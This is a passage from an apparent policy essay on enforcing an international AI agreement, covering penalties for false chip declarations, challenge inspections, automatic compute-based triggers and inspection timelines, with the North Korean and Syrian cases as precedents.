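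An AI agreement could stop deliveries of new chips, a penalty more closely related to the offence. In Scher and colleagues' draft, a technical body has to approve movements of chips, and it could refuse approval until the declarant had explained a false entry. The penalty would matter most to a state that depends on imports. It would have less effect on a state that makes its own chips, so the other members would need another way to deter that state.

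For companies, national law should distinguish between careless and deliberate errors. A company that files late or carelessly might deserve a fine that grows each week. Knowingly signing a false declaration, or destroying records that would expose it, should be a crime for the person responsible, because a large developer could treat even a heavy fine as a cost of doing business.

Refusing access also needs its own penalty, at least as severe as the one for a false declaration. If it were lighter, anyone with something to hide would do better to refuse access than to file a false declaration. The North Korean case shows that an agency can establish that access was refused even when it can't determine what the site contains.

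### Who may demand an inspection?

In North Korea, the IAEA's own staff found the discrepancies and its director general requested the inspection. Another approach lets any member state demand a "challenge inspection" of another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe, without giving figures, that states tend not to demand one when the violator has a powerful patron. This is easy to explain, because a small state that accuses a great power's ally risks losing trade or military help, and would share the benefit of exposing a violation with everyone else.

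Syria fits the pattern, at least loosely. Russia supported Assad, and it was mainly the OPCW's staff who kept asking about Syria's declaration. The problem would be worse in an AI agreement, because the most important suspects would be the United States and China. A country that rents most of its computing from American companies would hesitate to accuse one of them.

States should keep the right to demand an inspection, since their intelligence services may know about sites that the agency doesn't. But the agency should also be able to act on its own evidence. An automatic trigger like the one Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose could open an enquiry whenever the agency could not account for, say, 5 megawatts of power or 4,000 chips. The state in question could explain the discrepancy, but its allies could not block the enquiry. To prevent harassment, the members could cancel an inspection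 by a three-quarters vote.

The agency could have seven days to send its questions, the state 14 days to answer, and inspectors another seven to reach the site, for a total of 28 days. In North Korea, about seven months passed between the first signs of inconsistency and the formal request for a special inspection. A cluster of 4,000 H100s could complete about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 days and about 3 × 10²⁵ in seven months, which is three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.
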